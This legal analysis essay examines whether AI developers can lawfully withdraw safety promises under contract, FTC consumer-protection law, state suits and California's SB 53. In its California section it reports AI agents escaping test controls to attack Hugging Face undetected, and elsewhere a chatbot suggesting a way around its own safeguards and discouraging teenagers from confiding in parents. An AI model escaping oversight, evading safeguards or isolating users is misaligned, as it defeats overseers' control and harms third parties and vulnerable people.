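How long a promise lasts depends partly on how the developer describes its end. The majority thought nobody could reasonably measure the change in business conditions that Pacific Bell had named, so it treated the policy as open-ended. A developer that promises a safeguard "for as long as appropriate" would be in much the same position. If it promises the safeguard until 31 December 2027, or until a named law takes effect, anyone can check whether that point has come, and the developer would find it harder to stop early. Many statements give no end point. For example, Anthropic's privacy site tells users that Claude "remains ad-free", which describes its practice so far.

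Chief Justice George, who dissented, complained that a company could offer job security in good times and withdraw it in a downturn, when employees would most expect to rely on it. Safety promises have the same problem, since a promise to hold back a dangerous model is easy to keep until the developer has one. The majority's requirement of reasonable notice only partly solves this. Pacific Bell did warn its managers more than two years before the policy ended that it might not be able to continue it.

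Protective benefits do occasionally vest. In *Retired Employees v. Co. of Orange*, the California Supreme Court told a federal court that a county and its employees could form an implied contract giving retirees vested rights to health benefits "under certain limited circumstances", according to Renne Public Law Group's *California Supreme Court finds public employee benefits may ‘vest’ by implication*. But those rights had to come from formal legislation by a public body, so the case applies poorly to a company's blog post.

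### Objections to the comparison

Unlike workers who accept lower pay for decades, AI users have not deferred any wages and have usually given up far less.

Users have still given something. Subscribers paid in advance and supplied private text on stated terms. People can also rely on a service without earning wages from it, like the parent who switches chatbots because of a crisis protection. Lange compares the provider of an AI companion to a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust and then points out that he never formally promised anything. Lange thinks the adviser owes the client something despite any disclaimer in the contract, although he need not keep advising her forever. This is a moral argument, and courts give disclaimers more weight than Lange does. The argument is also weaker for people on free plans. A free user can object to training on chats she supplied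 under a no-training promise, but she would struggle to show that she had earned continued crisis routing.

Another objection is that no fund backs a safety promise. Pension plans normally hold money to pay benefits, whereas a bankrupt AI company's safeguards would stop when its servers shut down. The lack of a fund matters for crisis routing, which the developer has to pay for every day. It hardly matters for a promise not to train on old chats, because the developer loses the data but spends little money to leave it out. ERISA's ban on cutting earned benefits is separate from its funding rules, so a fund makes a benefit safer but doesn't determine whether it has been earned.

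The objection seems right for the many safeguards that protect other people. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent protects strangers, and a subscriber has not earned it by paying $240. Accrued rights make sense only for protections meant for the user herself, such as those covering her text and her conversations in a crisis.

Some users also want restrictions removed. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, removed sexually explicit role-play, and users described the change as a betrayal. Character.AI tightened its filters over 2023 and 2024, and characters that people had talked to for months began to refuse topics they used to discuss. If users earned a right to keep every feature, these users would have as good a claim to the less restricted chatbot as the subscriber has to the more cautious one. A developer that discovered a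 feature was harming teenagers would also have to keep it running until the last annual plan expired.

The pension comparison does not require that rule, which would be bad for safety. The Replika update mostly changed what the chatbot would do in future. At most, users had earned the rest of any term they had paid for and the conversations they had stored. A refund and a copy of the conversations could largely satisfy those claims without restoring the feature. Lange's exceptions for minors and third parties support the same conclusion.

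A restriction that the developer imposes on adults for their own good, against their wishes, is a harder case. Lange would demand a stronger justification for it and, where possible, a setting that leaves the choice to the user. A setting also suits someone who finds crisis routing patronising. She can give up her own protection, much as members of a British pension scheme can consent to a change in theirs, but not anyone else's.

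Finally, a fixed promise can block a better safeguard. If the developer's general model became better at handling crises than the cautious one, a literal reading of "always" would send people in distress to the worse model. It is more sensible to say that the user has earned the level of protection, not the method. Similarly, a British pension scheme can change a pension if an actuary confirms that the new version is worth at least as much.

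No profession like actuaries compares chatbot models, however, and an average can hide a loss. Suppose the cautious model responds well in 90 of every 100 test conversations, for adults and teenagers alike. The replacement responds well in 98 of 100 with adults but only 80 of 100 with teenagers. If three-quarters of the people in crisis are adults, the average rises from 90 to 93.5, even though teenagers are noticeably worse off. The comparison therefore has to cover the user's own group, and someone other than the developer should make it or at least check it.

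Developers have less room to substitute other safeguards for promises about data. A developer that replaces "we never train on your chats" with "we train on your chats after removing your name" has lowered the protection, however good its software is at finding names.

### Promises a developer must keep for everyone or no one

Pension law divides benefits between people and between years, but some safety promises can't be divided this way. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and the safeguards needed at each, and committed the company to pause. Anthropic could not have kept that commitment for people who subscribed before February 2026 and dropped it for everyone who joined later, because it either trains the model or doesn't.

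| Promise | Can the developer keep it for one user alone? | What she can reasonably claim |
|---|---|---|
| Not to train on her chats | Yes, by leaving out text from her account | The old terms for her old chats |
| To send her crisis conversations to a cautious model | Yes, while it still runs that model or an equally good one | Equivalent protection for the time she has paid for |
| To keep a favourite model available | In principle, but the cost per user rises as others leave | Notice and a copy of her history |
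| To refuse everyone help with making weapons | No, because strangers bear the risk | No personal right to keep it or waive it |
| Not to train a model above a danger threshold | No | No personal right to make it continue |

If each user had an accrued right to a promise made to all users, one subscriber out of millions could stop the developer from ever changing it. Courts are unlikely to accept that, even if the change is bad. The better conclusion is that users benefit from such a promise as a group, and no user earns an individual right to it.

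Breaking a collective promise while it is still in force is worse than amending it, and the damage can be harder to repair than when a developer breaks a promise to individual users. If a developer wrongly plans to train on old chats, it can leave them out of the next model. If it trains a dangerous model and someone steals it, restoring the promise afterwards does not undo the theft. Warning people before a change therefore matters more for collective promises than for individual ones.

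The people who relied on a collective promise may not be customers. One participant in the online discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that the company had broken promises "that people relied upon", but gave it credit for saying so in advance. Whatever those people were owed, they had not earned it by subscribing. If such a promise can be enforced at all, regulators are better placed to enforce it than any single subscriber.

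### The subscriber's two promises

Under the training promise, the chats she wrote from January to June should stay out of training permanently. Neither an email in June nor her continued use of the service after 1 July should change that unless she clearly agreed. For chats from July to December, she has only the weaker argument that leaving would have cost her $120, and a clear amendment clause with proper notice might defeat it. If the developer gave her no notice, the old promise should also cover what she wrote before she learned of the change.

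The crisis promise does not build up a benefit over time, so she has no claim for January to June unless the developer stopped the routing early. She has a decent claim to equally good protection from July to December because she has already paid for those months, unless the developer clearly reserved the power to remove the feature. The developer could largely meet this claim by offering her the $120 and enough time to move to another service. If it replaced the cautious model with one that handles conversations like hers at least as well, she has lost nothing she had earned.

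After 31 December, the user has no earned claim to crisis routing, or to the old rule for any new chats. If she renews with fair notice of the new terms, those terms apply, and only the chats she wrote under the old promise keep their protection.

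## When a withdrawn promise misleads or unfairly harms consumers

The subscriber may lose her contract claims because the crisis promise was only in a blog post or because the terms let the developer change its service. Consumer protection law may still help her, since a regulator does not have to prove the promise was part of a contract. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce. Broadly, a company deceives people by misleading them about something that matters to them, and treats them unfairly by causing serious harm that they could not avoid.

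### The test for deception

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, deception has three elements. First, the company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead consumers. Second, the FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or of an ordinary member of the target group if the company aims at a particular group, such as children. Third, the statement, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

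The crisis promise would be a strong basis for a deception case. "Always" is an express claim about a feature, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. If the developer's software recognised only 90 of every 100 crisis conversations, the promise was false in January, and withdrawing it in July would not excuse the developer for the previous six months.

A company does not have to tell customers everything about its product, but it can deceive them by leaving out a fact they need to understand what it has said. Whether a silent revision is deceptive therefore depends on what customers had been told. If a developer quietly weakened a paragraph that no customer had heard of, it would be hard to show that anyone was misled. But if it had emailed customers about a safeguard in March and dropped it without notice in July, the email would leave them believing the safeguard was still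 in place.

The FTC can also act on promises that a company made to someone else. Several AI companies repeated their White House commitments on their own websites. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"*, a post by the law firm Kelley Drye from the time of the pledges, argues that the FTC can enforce them because it has long treated broken public pledges as deceptive. For example, the FTC brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the US-EU Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data. The firm thought that promises to test models and report their limitations were specific enough to enforce, while other promises used looser words such as "developing" and "prioritizing".

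This argument seems right about the FTC's power but may overstate how useful that power is. The FTC would still have to show that the pledge was material to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because its developer tests it for biological weapons risks. As Kelley Drye admits, most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have ruled on few of these theories.

### The test for unfairness

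Congress wrote the modern unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC must prove all three conditions, but it does not need to show that the company made a false statement.

A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial harm, and so can a risk to health or safety. Emotional distress usually does not count by itself. A developer that stopped routing crisis conversations to a more cautious model would face a stronger unfairness claim if the change put lives at risk than if it only made subscribers feel betrayed.

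Whether users could avoid the harm depends mostly on what they knew and how hard it was to leave. A monthly subscriber who gets a clear warning can cancel. The woman who paid until December can also leave, but she loses $120, and someone in a crisis may struggle to compare chatbots.

The developer's best argument is often that withdrawing the safeguard benefits consumers. The cautious model may refuse harmless questions or give worse advice, and running it may make subscriptions more expensive. A regulator would have to weigh these drawbacks against the danger to people in crisis, and the developer usually has most of the evidence. The FTC would have a much easier case if the developer dropped the safeguard to save money and kept its prices the same.

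States use their own versions of the test. As the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI sets out, Florida courts have called a practice unfair if it offends established public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". A Florida appeals court has also used a three-part test like the federal one. California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, but the state's courts have never fully agreed on what "unfair" means in consumer cases.

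### Stopping a promise and continuing to advertise it

A developer can usually withdraw a promise lawfully if it does so honestly and only for the future. If it truthfully says on 1 June that it will stop a practice on 1 July, a customer who signs up in August has not been misled about it, and existing customers have a chance to leave before the change affects them. Consumer law also does not generally require companies to keep selling the same product.

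A company can still deceive people if it never meant to keep the promise, or if it stopped keeping it before announcing the change. If the subscriber's developer had stopped crisis routing in May, its July announcement would be accurate about future service, but customers would have relied on a false statement when they paid for May and June.

A company can also withdraw the promise in one place and leave it in another. If the developer changed its terms on 1 July but kept "We never train on your chats" on its sales page until September, it would mislead the people who signed up in between, even though their contracts allowed training. Help pages, app store descriptions and old advertisements can cause the same problem, and the chatbot itself may repeat the old promise if asked.

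A small Canadian case suggests that the company would be responsible for that answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay him. The decision does not bind American courts, but they seem unlikely to be more sympathetic to that argument.

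### Changing the terms of past dealings

The leading unfairness case on broken promises involved Orkin, a pest-control company. Between 1966 and 1975, Orkin sold termite treatments with a guarantee that customers could renew each year for a fixed fee for as long as they owned the building. In 1980 it told about 207,000 of these customers that the fee would rise by $25 or 40%, whichever was greater. The increase brought in more than $7 million.

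The FTC decided in 1986 that this was unfair, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988). Each customer's loss was fairly small, but the total was substantial. Customers got no better service for the higher fee, so no benefit outweighed the loss. They also could not have avoided it, because nothing in the contracts suggested that Orkin might raise the fee. Orkin, which had broken more than 200,000 contracts at once, objected that a mere breach of contract was not an unfair practice, but the court rejected this argument. The FTC ordered Orkin to lower the fees to the levels in the contracts.

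*Orkin* helps customers who have already paid for a safeguard, but AI developers, unlike Orkin, warn in their terms from the start that features may change. That could make it harder for a regulator to show that customers could not have expected the loss. The regulator could reply that the warning did little to correct a sales page that promised the safeguard for the whole year.

In 2004 the FTC applied similar reasoning to personal data. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their consent. It then began renting that information to marketers, including the age ranges and genders of customers' children. A couple of months later it rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and continued to rent the data it had collected under the old policy.

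The FTC alleged that Gateway had deceived customers by renting their data while its promise not to was still in effect, and by failing to notify them of the change as it had promised. It also alleged that applying the new policy to old data was unfair, a claim that did not depend on what Gateway had said about notice. Gateway settled, agreeing to get people's consent before sharing the data it had collected earlier and to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The FTC has relied ever since on the principle that applying a new policy to old data can be unfair.

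The FTC went further in 2023 with 1Health, a genetic testing company formerly called Vitagene. In 2020 the company had changed its privacy policy to let it share customers' health and genetic data with more kinds of business, including supermarket chains and supplement makers. It applied the new policy to people who had already sent in their DNA, without notifying them or getting their consent. The FTC alleged that the change was unfair even though 1Health had not yet started the wider sharing. 1Health settled and paid $75,000 for refunds.

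FTC staff applied these cases to AI in a February 2024 post, *AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*. They warned that a company might break the law if it started using customers' data for AI training and told them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. The post has no legal force, and *Gateway* and *1Health* were settlements, so a developer could still ask a court to reject the theory.

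The developer would have a better chance of winning a case about training on old chats than one about sharing them. Gateway gave marketers people's details, whereas a developer that only trains on the chats may never show them to anyone outside the company, so it would argue that the injury is not substantial. But a model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data, and the subscriber cannot take back what the model has learned from her conversations. The January to June chats are therefore her best consumer-law claim, particularly if the developer changed the policy quietly. A clear email in June with an easy way to opt out would weaken the deception claim much more than the unfairness claim, because the Gateway settlement required the company to get people's agreement rather than rely on their silence.

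### Firm and aspirational claims

Companies often defend a broken promise by calling it an aspiration. Courts accept that a company's vague praise for its own product, which lawyers call puffery, does not mislead reasonable people. A chatbot company probably can't be successfully sued just for calling itself "passionate about safety."

*Earth Island Institute v. Coca-Cola* (2024) limits this defence. Earth Island, an environmental group, sued Coca-Cola under the District of Columbia's consumer law over its sustainability claims, including goals to make all its packaging recyclable by 2025 and to use at least 50% recycled material by 2030. Earth Island alleged that these claims misled consumers because the company remained one of the world's largest plastic polluters. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the statements were aspirational and Coca-Cola had not promised consumers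 anything specific.

The District's highest court reversed the decision. It held that a statement about a goal can mislead people about what the company is doing now, and that a court can consider the overall impression that several statements create together. The case was at an early stage, so the court did not decide whether Coca-Cola had misled anyone. Its decision applies only to the District's law, which is unusually favorable to consumers and nonprofit groups that want to sue.

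This reasoning applies well to AI safety. A developer that says it "aims" to test every model thoroughly has not promised to succeed, but most readers would assume that it is trying. The statement could mislead them if the developer had already disbanded its testing team or cut testing time to a few days. A developer that tried and failed would have a good defence.

EU law draws the line between firm and aspirational promises more explicitly. Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (Directive 2005/29) covers companies that break a code of conduct. Breaking a commitment in the code is misleading if all of these are true:

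- The company has undertaken to be bound by the code and tells customers so in its marketing or sales.
- The commitment is firm, not aspirational, and someone can verify whether the company is keeping it.
- The breach is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made, such as subscribing.

The requirement that a promise be verifiable would exclude many promises in frontier safety frameworks. Outsiders can easily check a promise like "We will publish a safety report with each new model", but not OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimise" a risk. It is also unclear whether a framework that one developer writes for itself counts as a "code of conduct". The Directive defines a code as rules for "traders who undertake to be bound" by it, which more naturally describes an industry code with several members. A developer that breaks its own framework could still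 fall under the Directive's general ban on misleading statements.

The rule does not stop a company from leaving a code. But the Directive separately bans a company in all circumstances from claiming to be a signatory when it is not, so a developer that leaves a code has to remove the claim from its marketing as well. (EU rules on modifying a digital service are a separate matter, and may limit how the developer makes the change.)

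Since September 2026, the EU has barred companies from advertising promises of future environmental performance without a detailed and realistic plan that an independent expert regularly checks. No similar rule applies to AI safety promises, though this one would be a sensible model.

### The ChatGPT self-harm safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Their claims include product liability, negligence and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law.

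In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards. It based this on successive versions of OpenAI's instructions for how its models should behave:

| Date | What the family says the instructions required |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse to answer questions about self-harm |
| May 2024, shortly before the release of the model GPT-4o | Stay in the conversation, let users feel heard, and encourage them to seek help |
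| February 2025 | Treat suicide and self-harm as a risky situation that needs care, and no longer as disallowed content |

According to the family, Adam went from a few dozen messages a day in January 2025, 1.6% of them about self-harm, to about 300 a day in April, 17% of them about self-harm. This shows that his condition worsened after February, but not that the new instructions caused it. He could have sent more messages about self-harm because he was becoming more unwell.

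It is also debatable whether the May 2024 change weakened the protection. Abruptly refusing to talk to a suicidal person can make them feel abandoned, and OpenAI's new instructions still told the model to offer support and crisis resources. The February 2025 change is harder to defend if, as the family alleges, OpenAI kept a list of absolute prohibitions but removed suicide from it.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit. It said that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown signs of serious risk before he started using it. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibited bypassing its safeguards. The family alleges that the chatbot suggested a way around the safeguards.

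The terms are a weak answer to the allegation that OpenAI loosened its own rules, because a user's breach does not make a company's safety statements true. They may matter a great deal, though, to whether OpenAI caused the death. OpenAI had admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is important for parents to know before their child starts one.

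A deception claim based on the instructions is also difficult because OpenAI published both the 2024 and 2025 versions, though hardly any parent would have read them. The family would probably do better to compare what OpenAI told parents about safety with what the company knew about the system. If OpenAI kept reassuring the public while it removed protections, the combination could mislead people even if each document was accurate.

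OpenAI has since added protections, announcing in September 2025 that it would send some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons longer before answering. This is similar to the subscriber's crisis promise, though "some" is much weaker than "always". The following month, Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive because of mental health concerns, and would safely relax the restrictions in most cases now that it had reduced the serious problems. Such an open announcement is hard to call deceptive unless OpenAI had not reduced the problems.

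No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI is liable to the families. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases over psychological harm from ChatGPT (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). One dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because product liability law generally covers only products. OpenAI calls it a "software based service". In a similar case against Character.AI, a judge treated the company's chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design. Consumer protection laws also cover services, so regulators can largely avoid this question.

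In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg rejected an early challenge to the case and let it continue alongside a state lawsuit on behalf of Soelberg's mother's estate. He found the two cases different enough for both to proceed but did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reports that the families were still waiting in December to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

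### Florida and the eight states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and also claimed negligence and public nuisance (conduct that endangers the public at large). The Attorney General quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its social media posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers. The state alleges that OpenAI knew the chatbot often gave false or dangerous answers.

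Some of these statements are better evidence than others. "Core to our mission" is close to puffery by itself, though Florida could follow *Earth Island* and argue that it adds to a misleading overall impression. An assurance to parents is stronger evidence because it is a claim about the product that parents are likely to act on. Florida also alleges that the free version had no age checks and that the September 2025 parental controls worked only if families chose to link their accounts.

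The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke safety commitments that were still in force. It alleges that the company compressed months of GPT-4o testing into a week to launch a day before a rival Google model, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. Employees reportedly complained that OpenAI had treated its new Preparedness Framework as an afterthought. Such conduct would breach the commitments rather than withdraw them, and revising the framework later could not remedy the breach.

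Florida also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control highly advanced AI, but gave it only 1–2%, mostly on its oldest machines. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. A low figure in the first year would not necessarily have broken this promise, but OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later. The pledge was firm and could be checked, which makes it a better promise to sue over than most, but it was an unlikely reason to subscribe to ChatGPT. Florida leaves it out of its list of deceptive statements to consumers and instead uses it to show how Altman ran the company.

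On 14 October 2026 Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company put profit first and misled people into thinking ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents or the authorities. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* describes claims that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe for children under 13, and notes that Nebraska also relies on its law about designing online services for children.

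The states generally want financial penalties and an end to the practices they call deceptive, and Arkansas also wants to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* adds that the states want OpenAI to disclose its products' risks clearly. A deception claim naturally supports an order to disclose risks, but Arkansas will need to rely on the danger itself, rather than deception, to justify a halt to testing.

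OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. In response to Florida's suit, it called them "industry-leading", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual content. Arab News points out that all the states' allegations may date from before its release. If so, the new version could weaken the case for a court order without excusing any earlier deception. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

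### California and the nonprofits

California's case, filed on 16 November 2026, is mostly about the tests that OpenAI's agents escaped in July to attack Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

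An assurance of constant oversight is much easier to test than a general claim that a company cares about safety, since logs and staff records should show who was watching. OpenAI could argue that ordinary ChatGPT users paid no attention to its laboratory practices. That would be a decent argument in an FTC case, where the agency must show that the claim was material. An attorney general suing under California's law need only show that members of the public were likely to be deceived. The state also claims unfairness and public nuisance, and neither claim depends on what users believed.

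OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also said that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other companies' problems may show that the risk was hard to control, but they do little to rebut the claim that OpenAI told the public it was under control.

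Four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX four days earlier under the same California law. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI ask for a court order rather than money. They argue that the companies are building systems they cannot control and have no realistic plan to prevent the harm.

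Unusually for a consumer case, the nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They quote Altman's remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These warnings help show that the companies knew about the danger, but they make it harder to argue that the companies hid it. The unfairness claim fits better, because a person living near a hospital that an AI system attacks cannot avoid the harm by reading a warning. The nonprofits will also have to show that they themselves lost money or property, which California requires of private plaintiffs but not of the attorney general.

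None of these cases seems to have produced a ruling on whether a company broke the law. The day after California sued, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that the state's claims were still allegations.

### How penalties add up

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. It can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks an FTC order or certain FTC rules. In 2021 the US Supreme Court also ended the FTC's usual way of winning refunds directly in court, which left it with slower methods. Many state attorneys general can seek fines for a first violation, so the state cases are a more immediate financial threat to OpenAI.

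Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. California seeks $2,500 for each violation from each defendant, plus the return of money and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. California has no single method, but courts sometimes count each misleading communication as a violation. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson after an appeals court approved $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations, mostly misleading brochures and other marketing. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 10,000 Californians once each and counted each instance as a violation, the maximum would be $25 million per defendant. If it counted one blog post as one violation, the maximum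 would be $2,500.

The court orders may matter more to users than the fines, because a promise in a settlement with states is much harder to withdraw than one in a blog post. In August 2026, for example, Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, according to Arab News.

### The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, which a December 2025 presidential order had directed its chairman to issue. The FTC argues that consumers expect an AI system to give the most accurate or best answer it can, so a developer could deceive them by steering the system towards other goals, especially ideological ones, without telling them. Such a developer would have to stop the steering or display a prominent disclaimer.

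In their *Comments* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation oppose the proposed statement. They argue that a language model has no neutral original state, because developers have to choose which answers to reward before the model is useful. They compare the statement to a federal agency ordering newspapers to print a disclaimer if the agency thinks their editors put ideology before accuracy. They also argue that the FTC cannot use the statement to override state AI laws.

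The proposal would do little for users who lose a safeguard, because it covers what developers add to a model's behaviour, not what they remove. It could also discourage some protections if the FTC read "accuracy" broadly. A developer that quietly sent crisis conversations to a cautious model might worry that the FTC would call this steering. Telling users would remove most of that risk, and the subscriber's developer had done so. Anthropic's hidden downgrading of certain requests in 2026 would have carried more risk, although it was a safety measure and the FTC is mainly targeting ideology.

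A policy statement also does not change the FTC Act, and courts can reject the FTC's reading of the Act. The three groups accept that the FTC keeps "ample authority" over AI companies' data practices, security claims and marketing. *Orkin* and the data cases would so remain the better guide to withdrawn promises even if the FTC adopts the statement.

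## Laws and regulators' agreements that govern changes to safety frameworks

Consumer law applies to a withdrawn safety commitment only if the withdrawal misled people or harmed them unfairly. Since January 2026, California has also regulated frontier safety frameworks directly, and New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice sets comparable rules for developers that sign it. Developers under these rules must follow their own frameworks and explain changes to them, but users get no right to keep the old version of a framework.

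The main state duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Their frameworks must address catastrophic risk, which the state laws define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

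The developer's two promises to the subscriber don't concern risks of this kind, so it could stop routing crisis conversations to the cautious model, or start training on her chats, without changing its safety framework.

### California's SB 53

A developer's central duty under California's SB 53 is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the statute's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and how it will update the framework itself. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a "material modification", publish the new text and a justification.

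The duty to comply gives users a protection that contract law usually doesn't, because it applies even if no customer ever read the framework. A developer whose framework promises that outsiders will test every model breaks the law if it releases one without those tests. Amending the framework a month later should not excuse the release, because the developer had to follow the version in force that day.

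SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The rule on changes is looser. California's lawmakers did not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, and Zhu notes that the phrase applies to the framework as a whole, not to individual commitments. A developer could therefore argue that weakening one sentence in a forty-page document was not material, though that argument would be weak if the sentence said when to hold back a model.

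SB 53 sets no standard for how well a developer must justify a change to its safety framework. "Our competitors do not do this" would probably be enough if it were true, but a false reason could breach the law's ban on misleading statements.

A justification explains why a framework changed but may not list everything that changed. Zhu found that developers' own accounts do not fully describe most material changes, and wants the law to require a list as well. Anthropic comes closest so far, having published a marked-up copy of each revision of its voluntary policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes, all of them marked. The changelog and version history described the substance of only three.

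Developers may also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Outsiders could find it very hard to notice a change inside a redacted passage.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a developer that ignored its framework for several models might face several penalties.

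SB 53 does not give users a right to sue, but it doesn't expressly forbid private suits, and it preserves remedies under other laws. The California Supreme Court held in *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013) that private plaintiffs can sometimes use the Unfair Competition Law to rely on a statute that gives them no right to sue. A user might try this with SB 53, but would need to have lost money or property, which is difficult to show when the broken promise was about testing models for biological weapons risks. I don't expect many such cases to succeed.

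Employees are better able to expose a breach. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks who report violations to the attorney general, and large developers must give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

### Allegations under SB 53

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is the closest SB 53 has come to being tested. OpenAI defended releasing the model without the disputed misalignment safeguards by arguing that its framework requires them only for models that can also act alone over long periods. Gallagher, who made the allegation in an article for the Midas Project, adds that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability. If so, OpenAI can't be very confident that the model lacked it.

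OpenAI may have violated the statute in two ways, and the good-faith exemption covers only one. The exemption could excuse OpenAI's statement that it was activating the safeguards if the company reasonably believed its own reading. It does not cover the duty to comply with a framework, so if the stricter reading is correct, an honest mistake would affect only the size of the penalty for noncompliance.

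OpenAI might also dispute which document counts. The Preparedness Framework looks like the relevant one, since OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework came out three months after the release, but a court could disagree.

Gallagher's article does not mention a formal complaint to the state, and the attorney general does not seem to have announced any action over the release, so the allegation remains untested. California did sue OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, mainly under consumer and public nuisance law.

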